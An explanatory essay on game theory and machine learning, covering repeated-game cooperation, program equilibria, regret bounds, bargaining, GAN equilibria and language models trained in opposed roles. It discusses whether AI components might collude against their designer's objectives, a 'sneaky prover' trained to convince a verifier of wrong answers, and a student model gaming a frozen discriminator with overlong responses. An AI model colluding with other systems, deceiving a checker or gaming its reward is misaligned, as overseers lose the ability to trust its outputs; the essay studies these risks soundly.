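Agents that can't make commitments may still cooperate if they meet every day. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 tomorrow. It is between 0 and 1, and is lower if the agents are impatient or may not meet again. Suppose both agents steal daily without intervening in each other's thefts, but permanently stop stealing after any intervention. An agent that keeps to this arrangement gets 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). One that intervenes today gets 2 and then nothing. Keeping to the arrangement gives at least as high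 a total if δ is ½ or more.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 has the same threshold. Against GRIM, which responds to one defection by defecting forever, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½. At δ = 0.9, cooperation yields 30 and defection yields 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperation yields 5 and defection about 5.67, so the agreement no longer holds.

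The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so does an arrangement where Row always cooperates and Column defects every second round, which gives Row an average of 1.5 and Column an average of 4. Row keeps cooperating because it would average only 1 if Column responded to a defection by always defecting.

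The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict that it will happen. It also allows for extortion strategies, which push the other player into unequal deals, and for sellers who keep prices high by threatening a price war.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that meet only once may still cooperate if each knows how the other makes decisions. Game theorists model this by having each player submit a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

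The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and a player who submits any other program against it gets a payoff of at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. It is fragile because adding a single comment to one copy makes the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out.

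Barasz and colleagues studied a sturdier program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Mutual defection may seem equally possible, as with the cookie commitments, but Löb's theorem from mathematical logic rules it out. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for some statement X, it can prove X itself.

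Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If X has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and X is true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. FairBots that search only proofs up to some length also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, avoids this because it cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

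Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one cooperates outright and the rest copy it. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.2 against this one, while one that always cooperates gets 3. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 1.9 more on average and the number of simulations grows exponentially.

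Programs with different designs can cooperate too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that the various proof-based programs cooperate with one another. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that cooperate with sufficiently similar opponents without reading all of their code. But folk theorems also hold for program games, so many outcomes can be equilibria, including one in which both programs always defect.

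These results support Yudkowsky's claim that clever agents could cooperate even if they meet only once, but they don't show that training would produce such agents. Christiano distinguishes an agent whose overall policy leads to the best outcome for it from an agent that makes whichever decision leads to the best outcome for it at the time it acts. The first may cooperate because its opponent responds to its policy, while the second defects because its opponent's program is already fixed.

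### What gradient descent rewards

Christiano describes, and then argues against, a cautious view of collusion. On this view, if a designer optimises one part of a system for X and another for Y, the designer should assume that the whole will pursue some mixture of X and Y, and never a third objective that the designer had in mind. Nor is it very reassuring, on this view, to block one way for the parts to reach an agreement, because they still stand to gain from finding another.

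Christiano's own view is that the danger depends on how the parts learn. Gradient descent on an immediate loss doesn't reward a part for doing its own task worse in order to influence another part. The argument rests on a theorem about regret, the standard measure of how well an agent learns over many rounds. In round t, the agent chooses parameters xₜ and then has the loss fₜ(xₜ). Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total for the best fixed choice x* on the same losses:

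regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(x*)

Suppose that the losses are convex, that no two allowed choices are further apart than D, and that no gradient is longer than G. A gradient step with learning rate α then changes the squared distance from the agent to x* by at most

−2α(fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x*)) + α²G²

The first term moves the agent towards x* in any round where it did worse than x* would have done. The squared distance starts at D² or less and can't fall below zero, so adding up all the rounds gives

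regret ≤ D²/(2α) + αG²T/2

With α = D/(G√T), the right-hand side is GD√T. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) proves a bound of 1.5GD√T for step sizes that shrink over time, so the agent doesn't have to know T in advance. The average regret per round therefore falls towards zero, even if the losses change completely from one round to the next.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with this guarantee must learn to act selfishly. If the agent's parameter is its probability of cooperating, then D = 1. The slope of its loss is at most 2, so G = 2 and the regret is at most 3√T, or 300 after 10,000 rounds. Cooperating in a round adds at least 1 to the agent's loss compared with defecting against the same move. On average, the agent can therefore cooperate in at most 300 of the 10,000 rounds, whatever the other player does. In the cookie game, an agent with the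 same guarantee learns to intervene whenever the other player steals, as the owner wants.

The theorem covers only what the agent itself will give up. Another part of the system may still try to influence the agent by changing the situations it faces, but Christiano points out that this is true of any software.

### Where the guarantee stops

Christiano acknowledged that neural networks don't have convex losses and set the problem aside. Gradient descent might also produce a network that itself plans and pursues goals, and the theorem wouldn't apply to that network's plans. He saw little reason to expect this but didn't rule it out. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that already plan in this way, so both could be right about different systems.

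The guarantee has another limit even when the losses are convex. Ordinary regret compares the agent's loss with what it would have been if the agent had played other moves while its opponent kept reacting to the original ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this situation is impossible. They propose policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have been if the agent had played the other moves from the start and the opponent had reacted to them.

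An agent that always defects against GRIM has no ordinary regret, because defecting was the better reply to GRIM's move in every round. It gets 5 + 99 = 104 over 100 rounds. It would have got 300 by always cooperating, so its policy regret is 196.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. In their proof, the opponent bases all later losses on the agent's first move, so the agent cannot learn from a mistake. The GRIM strategy is nearly as harsh, since it never cooperates again with a learner that defects once to see what happens.

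Opponents with short memories are easier, and the fix is to hold each move for a whole batch of rounds and learn from the average result. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, shows why this works. A learner that reconsiders every round gains 1 or 2 by defecting, depending on what tit-for-tat is about to do. With batches of ten rounds, the averages are:

| Learner's previous batch | Cooperate for ten rounds | Defect for ten rounds |
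|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| **Defected** | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Cooperating now has the higher payoff in both rows, so the same selfish learning rule will learn to cooperate, but more slowly. When the original rule's regret grows like √T, the bound on the batched version's policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 10,000 for a million rounds.

The only change to the learner's objective here is how many rounds each piece of feedback covers, so Christiano's argument depends heavily on the word "immediate". An agent rewarded over a long horizon may benefit from giving up something now if doing so changes what the other agent does in later rounds. Christiano accepts this, and advises against combining several agents with conflicting long-term goals unless some mixture of those goals is acceptable. Designers can instead train agents to maximise only their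 next payoff, which removes the incentive to cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

An agent sometimes cannot have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret. Against tit-for-tat, low ordinary regret requires defecting in almost every round, which earns about 1 per round, while low policy regret requires earning about 3 per round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that such conflicts exist using different payoffs, where repeating the same move always earns ½ but switching would have earned 1 in that round.

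They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use stable learning rules with low ordinary regret, because both then have low policy regret too. A rule is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves barely changes the rule's next move, and several standard methods are stable. But two such learners still end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, because a short spell of cooperation by one has almost no effect on the other. The outcome would be different if one of them reacted quickly, like tit-for-tat, and the other looked far enough ahead to notice.

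The idea also applies to agents that adjust whole strategies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares a learner's performance with that of the best fixed policy, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy.

### Choosing between compromises

Agents that can bargain still have to agree on which compromise to adopt. *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 from going together to the concert they prefer, 1 from going together to the other, and 0 from going alone. If each insists on their own favourite, both get 0. In one equilibrium, each independently picks their favourite two thirds of the time. They then end up apart in five cases out of nine and average ⅔ each, less than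 they would get from going together to either concert. Tossing a coin to choose the concert and going together would give each 1.5 on average.

Without such symmetry, a fair outcome is less obvious. Suppose two agents have 100 hours of computing time to divide, and get nothing if they disagree. The first can use all 100 hours, but the second can use only 50. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over disagreement, which here gives each agent 50 hours. The rule that Binois and colleagues describe moves each agent the same fraction of the way towards its ideal, here 100 hours for the first and 50 for the second, so they get about 67 and 33 hours. Both divisions are Pareto optimal, and each agent can defend the rule that favours it, but if neither gives way, they both get nothing.

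Private information is another obstacle. A seller who would accept 40 and a buyer who would pay 60 can both gain from a sale, but each may misstate their limit to get a better price, and sometimes the sale falls through. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary trading procedure can prevent all such failures without an outside subsidy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the losses from failed bargains may grow as the bargainers become more capable. So Christiano's cautious assumption that agents able to talk will reach an efficient compromise holds only if they agree on a rule and know enough about each other.

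### Agents that disagree about the facts

If agents have the same beliefs and can agree to use lotteries, any Pareto optimal bargain maximises some fixed weighted sum of their payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi proved a well-known version of this result. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that the result fails when the agents have different beliefs.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

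A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this deal. Let r be the weight on Alice's payoff and 1 − r the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). So whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Bob everything if r is below ⅓, splits the cake if r is between ⅓ and ⅔, and gives Alice everything if r is above ⅔. Critch and Russell also check the ties at ⅓ and ⅔, and find that the robot can't carry out the deal there either.

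The theorem replaces the fixed weights with ones that change as the robot observes the world. At each step, the robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob both start with a weight of ½ and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is more than ⅔, so she gets the whole cake. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would shrink by the same factor, so their ratio would stay the same, as in Harsanyi's case.

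A single optimiser can still find the bet if it chooses the robot's whole policy in advance. With equal weights, it maximises the average of Alice's expected utility under her beliefs and Bob's under his. The bet scores 27 on this measure, and the even split scores 20. Multi-objective optimisation can therefore represent the bet, but only if each objective includes its owner's beliefs.

Whether the bargain is a good one is less clear. Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27. If the probability of a red cake is p, Alice gets 30p on average and Bob gets 30(1 − p), for a total of 30, while an even split always gives a total of 40. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, since otherwise each might learn from the other's willingness to bet. They also note that both must keep to the contract after the bet is settled. If the cake turns out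 to be red, Bob gets nothing and would rather renegotiate, so the deal depends on his keeping to it anyway.

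## Experiments on GANs and on language models trained in opposed roles

At a Nash equilibrium, neither network of a GAN can do better by changing alone. A trained GAN can therefore be tested by freezing the discriminator, continuing to train the generator, and seeing whether the generator's loss falls. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, ran this test on six GANs. The six covered three versions (two Wasserstein GANs and one with the original loss), each trained on two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the celebrity photographs of CelebA. All six used DCGAN, a convolutional design from 2015. Each generator had 200,000 updates of normal training and then 10,000 more against the frozen discriminator.

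In all six cases the loss fell quickly from the start of the extra training, and the images lost all their quality. The trained networks were therefore not at a Nash equilibrium. The generator can exploit a frozen discriminator's mistakes, which the discriminator keeps correcting in normal training.

### What trained GANs settle into

A falling loss could also mean that training hadn't finished. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) had already examined this by measuring gradients and curvature at the end of training. It used the non-saturating loss and a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty on three problems: a one-dimensional mixture of two bell curves, MNIST, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks ranged from one with a single hidden layer to a ResNet that was then state of the art.

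The slopes were small, so the networks were close to a critical point. Berard and colleagues then computed the largest eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian, which describe how a small displacement from that point changes during training. A positive real part means the displacement shrinks, and a nonzero imaginary part means it rotates. Most of the points attracted the networks, and all the GANs showed rotation. The circling in the Dirac-GAN therefore also occurs in GANs that produce images.

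The generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, rather than at a minimum. Its images still scored well. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too.

A game with two parameters shows how agents can settle at a point that one of them would gain by leaving. The first agent chooses x to lower, and the second chooses y to raise,

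V = −½x² + 2xy − y²

At x = y = 0 both agents' slopes are zero, but this point is not a Nash equilibrium. If y stayed at 0, the first agent's loss would be −½x², so any change in x would lower it. However, the second agent's best reply to any x is y = x, which turns the first agent's loss into +½x². Naive learners with small enough steps spiral into the origin. Berard and colleagues call this dynamic stability and compare it to a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle is rotating.

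These GANs are now outdated as image generators, but the experiments still matter for the theory because they show that a GAN can work well without reaching the solution its designers were aiming for.

### GAN games without a Nash equilibrium

In some GANs there is no Nash equilibrium to reach. The theorem of Farnia and Ozdaglar concerns real data that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction, where σ is greater than 1. The generator takes standard normal noise z and outputs Wz + u. The largest singular value of W is at most 1, so the generator can shift the noise but can't stretch it. Its output is always less spread out than the data. Under these assumptions, three kinds of GAN have no Nash equilibrium:

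- the original GAN and a wider family called f-GANs, if the discriminator can be any function and the noise has as many dimensions as the data;
- the second-order Wasserstein GAN, which measures the cost of turning one distribution into the other by squared distance;
- the ordinary Wasserstein GAN in one dimension, where the slope of the discriminator's score can't exceed 1.

In the second case, there isn't even a local equilibrium if the discriminator is quadratic.

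The original GAN in one dimension shows why. Suppose σ is 2 and the generator outputs the noise unchanged. The best discriminator, p_data / (p_data + p_g), then gives a value of 0 a 0.33 probability of being real, compared with 0.69 for a value of 2 and 0.995 for a value of 4. Values far from zero look real because the data produce them more often than the generator does. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting all its output far from zero, even though real data are rare there too. The data have thicker tails than any generator the theorem allows, so the generator can always gain in this way when the discriminator is at its best.

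An equilibrium does exist in the realisable case, where some allowed generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. At that equilibrium the discriminator gives everything the same score, as in the original GAN theory. Farnia and Ozdaglar argue that this case matters little in practice, because designers usually restrict the generator, and a generator that matched the training sample exactly would only have memorised it.

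Zhang (2022), in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, finds that when the sample is finite, the discriminator can exploit random differences between the real and generated samples even in the realisable case, where the correct generator is available. With one family of discriminators, there is almost surely no Nash equilibrium. With another, which takes into account that shifting the data in time doesn't change their statistics, an equilibrium exists and approaches the correct generator as the sample grows.

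A GAN can have an equilibrium even when the generator fails to match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar reverse their example so that the data are narrower than the noise and the generator can't shrink the noise. In one dimension, the Wasserstein GAN's best discriminator then scores x as −|x|, which rewards the generator for keeping its output as close to zero as it can. The generator already does this, so it doesn't change. In the original example, the best score is +|x|, which pushes the generator's output away from zero without limit.

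### An equilibrium that allows a reply

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker kind of solution, the proximal equilibrium, which gives the discriminator a limited chance to respond. They replace the value function V with

V_prox(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²]

where D′ is the discriminator's reply. The last term charges for the size of the change, which depends on how much the slopes of D′ and D differ on real data. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with this new value function.

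The number λ sets the size of the penalty on replies. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out replies and the definition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 replies carry no penalty, so the generator has to do as well as possible against the best discriminator. In the game with two parameters, suppose λ = 1 and the penalty depends on the change in y. At y = 0, V_prox is x²/6, so the first agent no longer gains by leaving the origin. The origin is a proximal equilibrium for every λ up to 2.

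For the second-order Wasserstein GAN, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that if the set of best discriminators is convex, the generator closest to the data forms a proximal equilibrium with its best discriminator for a suitable λ. They prove a related theorem for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN. Convexity is a strong assumption for neural networks, so they also repeated the freezing test on the trained GANs, this time letting the discriminator take 50 optimisation steps in response to the generator, with λ = 0.1. The value function changed little and the images kept their quality.

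Training on V_prox from the start also raised the inception score on CIFAR-10, a measure of how recognisable and varied the generated images are. The score rose from 4.16 to 4.56 and from 2.52 to 4.23 for two sizes of Wasserstein GAN, and from 5.12 to 5.72 for a GAN with the original loss. Some of the improvement may come from extra discriminator training, because each of the discriminator's replies took 20 steps, while ordinary training gave it five updates per generator update.

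### Learning without a shrinking divergence

The original theory also suggests tracking a GAN's progress by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the real and generated distributions are. The generator minimises this divergence when the discriminator is ideal. If training worked by reducing the divergence at every step, it would fail whenever the two distributions didn't overlap. For example, if the real data lie on one line and the generated data on a parallel line, the divergence is log 2 whatever the gap between them, so the generator has no gradient to follow.

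Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested this case in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, and a GAN with the non-saturating loss moved its output onto the line of real data. They trained each version for 200,000 steps, with five discriminator updates per step, and averaged their measurements over 1,000 random starts per setting. The fit could get worse in higher dimensions, and giving the discriminator 100 updates per step also made the results worse. Even so, one success refutes the claim that the task is impossible.

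They then trained GANs on coloured MNIST digits, CelebA and CIFAR-10, trying 27 combinations of settings for each model. Slope penalties that other researchers designed for Wasserstein and zero-sum GANs also helped the non-saturating GAN, though some runs still produced only a narrow range of images. The penalties helped even outside the theories that motivated them, which suggests that they work by improving training dynamics.

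Unlike a model with a single loss, a GAN may therefore learn through steps that don't reduce any known measure of its distance from the data.

### R3GAN and later stabilisers

Many later GANs relied on poorly understood tricks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues replaced these tricks with a better loss and built a simpler model, R3GAN. The loss depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can move all its images just across a single boundary between real and fake, which encourages it to produce only a few kinds of image. R3GAN's loss in effect draws a separate boundary near each real image.

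Huang and colleagues tested the loss on StackedMNIST, which combines three digits in each image and so has 1,000 equally common types. They varied the loss and the slope penalties on the discriminator:

| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | training diverged | 693 types |
| Paired | training diverged | 1,000 types |

Both runs diverged early when the penalty applied only to the discriminator's gradient on real images, although both losses have proofs of convergence near the equilibrium. The discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded, which the penalty did not prevent.

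The new loss improved image quality mainly by allowing the use of better networks. Huang and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images. A lower FID is better. On photographs of faces, StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020, had an FID of 7.52 after a short training run. Removing its tricks raised this to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern network designs lowered it further to 7.05. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75 and StyleGAN2 reached 3.78.

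Huang and colleagues didn't test R3GAN on large, varied images or on generating images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies it to a more specialised task, generating images of embryos.

The running average that Nowinowski and Krawiec use to stop the Dirac-GAN from circling also helps larger GANs. With it, the FID of one GAN trained on faces fell from 3.90 to 3.15, and the GAN matched the old model's quality after about a third as many training images. Each image took about 50% longer to process, so reaching that quality took about half the time. The FID of a transformer-based GAN got slightly worse, rising from 2.17 to 2.27. The method also made training less erratic. Given the same noise at different stages of training, the ordinary GAN produced faces that kept changing, while the new one's faces still looked like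 the same person.

### Letting the weaker network catch up

*Cooperate or Compete* (Babu, Guravannavar and Hulgeri, 2022) instead treats training as a repeated game in which the networks cooperate, since cooperation can benefit players who do not know when a game will end. The method updates a network only if it performs worse on the current batch of data than it did on the previous one.

Babu and colleagues report better samples and about 25% less training time on a sine wave, overlapping ellipses, concentric circles and MNIST digits. The evidence is weak because they don't report repeated runs, and because each skipped update saves time whether or not it helps learning. Performance also varies by chance between batches, so the rule may update the wrong network.

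The proposal is better described as a training schedule, because it isn't cooperation in the sense of leaving both agents better off than selfish behaviour would. Each update still follows a network's own gradient. The training program sets which network waits, so neither network gives anything up in return for a later benefit, and neither could penalise the other for not waiting. Babu and colleagues also don't show that both networks end up with lower losses. Even that result could be a bad sign, because both losses can fall when the generator produces grey squares and the discriminator classifies them as real.

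Schedules do matter. *Deciding When to Switch* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test to choose how many updates each network gets before the other takes over. The test works like a series of bets. While the discriminator is training, each new pair of a real and a generated image pays more if the discriminator tells them apart well. If it couldn't separate them by more than a chosen amount, the winnings would have at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, so training switches to the generator when they do. A second series of bets detects when the generator has largely overcome the frozen discriminator, and training switches back.

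Kim and colleagues compared this with fixed schedules on CIFAR-10, using five runs of 100,000 generator updates for each. The table gives the average of each run's best FID:

| Schedule | Non-saturating loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator update per generator update | 83.4 | 80.3 |
| The same, with different learning rates | 35.0 | 31.1 |
| Five discriminator updates per generator update | 17.5 | 13.5 |
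| Chosen by the test | 15.9 | 13.2 |

The choice between one and five discriminator updates made far more difference than the test did. With the hinge loss, another common GAN loss, the test's advantage over five updates was about the size of the variation between runs. In a separate experiment with 16 clusters of points, the discriminator usually got its maximum number of updates late in training, while the generator often got only one. As the generated points became more realistic, the discriminator needed more training to distinguish them from real ones.

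### Adversarial losses in fast image and video generators

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs, but they are slow because they turn noise into an image over many steps. Nowinowski and Krawiec note that developers now often use a GAN loss to train a faster copy of a diffusion model.

*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) trains a fast copy of a diffusion model with two losses. The first is low when a discriminator classifies the copy's images as real, and the second is low when those images agree with the original model's. The copy minimises a weighted sum of the two and generates an image in one to four steps. It is therefore an agent in a game against the discriminator, and its own training is also a case of multi-objective optimisation. Agreement with the original model gives the copy a target that doesn't move when the discriminator changes.

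Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, applied the approach to video. They took a trained diffusion model and continued training it against real videos with a GAN loss. The resulting model generates two seconds of 1280 × 720 video in a single step. Training still needed a slope penalty to stay stable, but the exact penalty took too much computation for such a large model. They approximated it by adding a little noise to real videos and penalising the discriminator if the noise changed its score.

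### A student that imitates a teacher's text

A language model can also learn from a discriminator. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, usually by predicting the teacher's responses word by word. This trains the student only on the teacher's text, so it may do badly when it has to continue from its own.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, had the student write its own responses and trained a discriminator to compare them with the teacher's. If s_T and s_S are the scores of the teacher's and the student's responses to the same prompt, the discriminator's loss is

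−log [1 / (1 + e^−(s_T − s_S))]

The loss is about 0.13 when the teacher's response scores 2 points higher than the student's, and 0.69 when the scores are equal. The student is trained to raise this loss, so the game is zero-sum. Like R3GAN's loss, it depends only on the difference between two scores.

Training begins with ordinary distillation, so that the student's responses aren't too easy to recognise. Then, for each batch of prompts, the student writes responses, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those with high scores. The discriminator also learns from each batch to tell the new responses from the teacher's. After training, a student with 14 billion parameters was comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, as judged by another language model on their answers to a set of user prompts.

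When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned to get high scores with excessively long responses. The discriminator therefore had to keep learning, as in the frozen-discriminator test on GANs.

### One model sets problems and another solves them

In a second arrangement, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. The designer hopes that the problems will get harder as the solver improves, so that training doesn't need problems written by people. If both models were rewarded for correct answers, both could earn rewards from trivial problems such as 1 + 1, but if the proposer were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it would write impossible ones.

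Two systems reward the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Let p be the proportion of the solver's attempts that succeed. In *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), the proposer's reward is 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1. In *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), it is 1 − 2|p − ½|, before a penalty for repetitive problems.

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* | Proposer's reward in *R-Zero* |
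|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving aside penalties for badly formatted answers, the solver's average reward is p in both systems. In *Absolute Zero*, the solver's and proposer's rewards therefore add up to 1 for every p above 0, so a single optimiser that maximised the sum would gain nothing by choosing hard problems over trivial ones. In *R-Zero*, the sum peaks at 1.5 when p = ½, so a single optimiser would keep the solver failing half the time. The designer wants neither outcome. The solver improves because it maximises only its own reward, and the proposer then has to find harder problems.

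*Absolute Zero* trains one language model in two roles, writing small programming tasks and solving them. The tasks include predicting a program's output and finding an input that produces a given output. A Python interpreter runs the programs, rejects invalid tasks and checks the answers. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on the rewards from both roles. The roles share all their parameters, so they aren't strictly separate agents, but each update treats the other role's behaviour as fixed, as a naive learner does. The training used no human-written problems, and it raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters by about 10 percentage points on coding and mathematics tests.

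*R-Zero* trains two copies of a model in turn, freezing one while the other learns. One copy, the proposer, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question several times. No program checks the answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Over three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning.

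However, this means p measures how often the solver agrees with itself. As the questions got harder, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the solver was increasingly learning from wrong answers. An outside check, like the interpreter in *Absolute Zero*, prevents this, but many subjects have no such check.

### One model has to convince another

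A third arrangement pairs a prover, which argues for an answer, with a verifier, which decides whether to accept it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier to judge correctly and the prover to defend one fixed answer, whether or not it was true. If only valid arguments can convince the verifier, the prover's success or failure is evidence of whether the answer is true.

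The players can also settle into a useless Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover's messages and the messages contain no information. The prover then gains nothing by making its messages informative, and the verifier gains nothing by reading them. Anil and colleagues found that the game works better when the verifier first commits to a way of judging and the prover then responds to it.

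Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used the idea to make a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. Their game has three roles:

- The verifier, a much smaller model, predicts whether a solution is correct.
- The helpful prover gets a high reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier.
- The sneaky prover gets a high reward for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.

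In each round, the verifier first learns from solutions whose correctness is known. Reinforcement learning then trains the two provers against it, and their new solutions become training data for the next verifier.

The helpful prover and the verifier have partly shared interests, since both do well when the verifier accepts a correct solution. Without the sneaky prover, they could reach a trivial agreement in which the verifier accepts everything. Once nearly all the helpful prover's solutions were correct, the verifier would rarely be wrong, but its approval would not indicate whether a solution was correct. The sneaky prover's incorrect solutions raise the verifier's loss under this policy, much as a discriminator raises a generator's loss for producing grey squares.

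Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. By contrast, when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check. However, this model solved more problems than the helpful prover, so there was a trade-off between legibility and accuracy.

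## Experiments that merge several objectives into one update

A self-driving car has to find lanes, detect objects and estimate where there is free space from the same camera images. Engineers often train one network for all three tasks because it needs less computation than three separate ones. The tasks don't have to oppose each other as a GAN's generator and discriminator do, so a single optimiser can resolve conflicts between their objectives within each update. Designers can apply the same idea to separate agents by giving them a common objective.

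### Combining the tasks' gradients

The simplest update adds up the tasks' gradients. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step that lowers one loss as fast as possible then raises the other. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict is most harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature. The longer gradient then dominates the sum, and because of the curvature, the step lowers the dominant task's loss less, and raises the other task's loss more, than a linear estimate from the gradients would suggest.

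Their method, PCGrad, uses gradient projection, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

which is at right angles to g₂, and changes g₂ in the same way using the original g₁. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), the new gradients are (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), and their sum is (0.8, 1.4). If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them alone.

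With more than two tasks, PCGrad goes through the other tasks in random order, and removing one conflict can create another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the effort example, the gradients are opposite at every compromise between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so PCGrad may stop at any of them.

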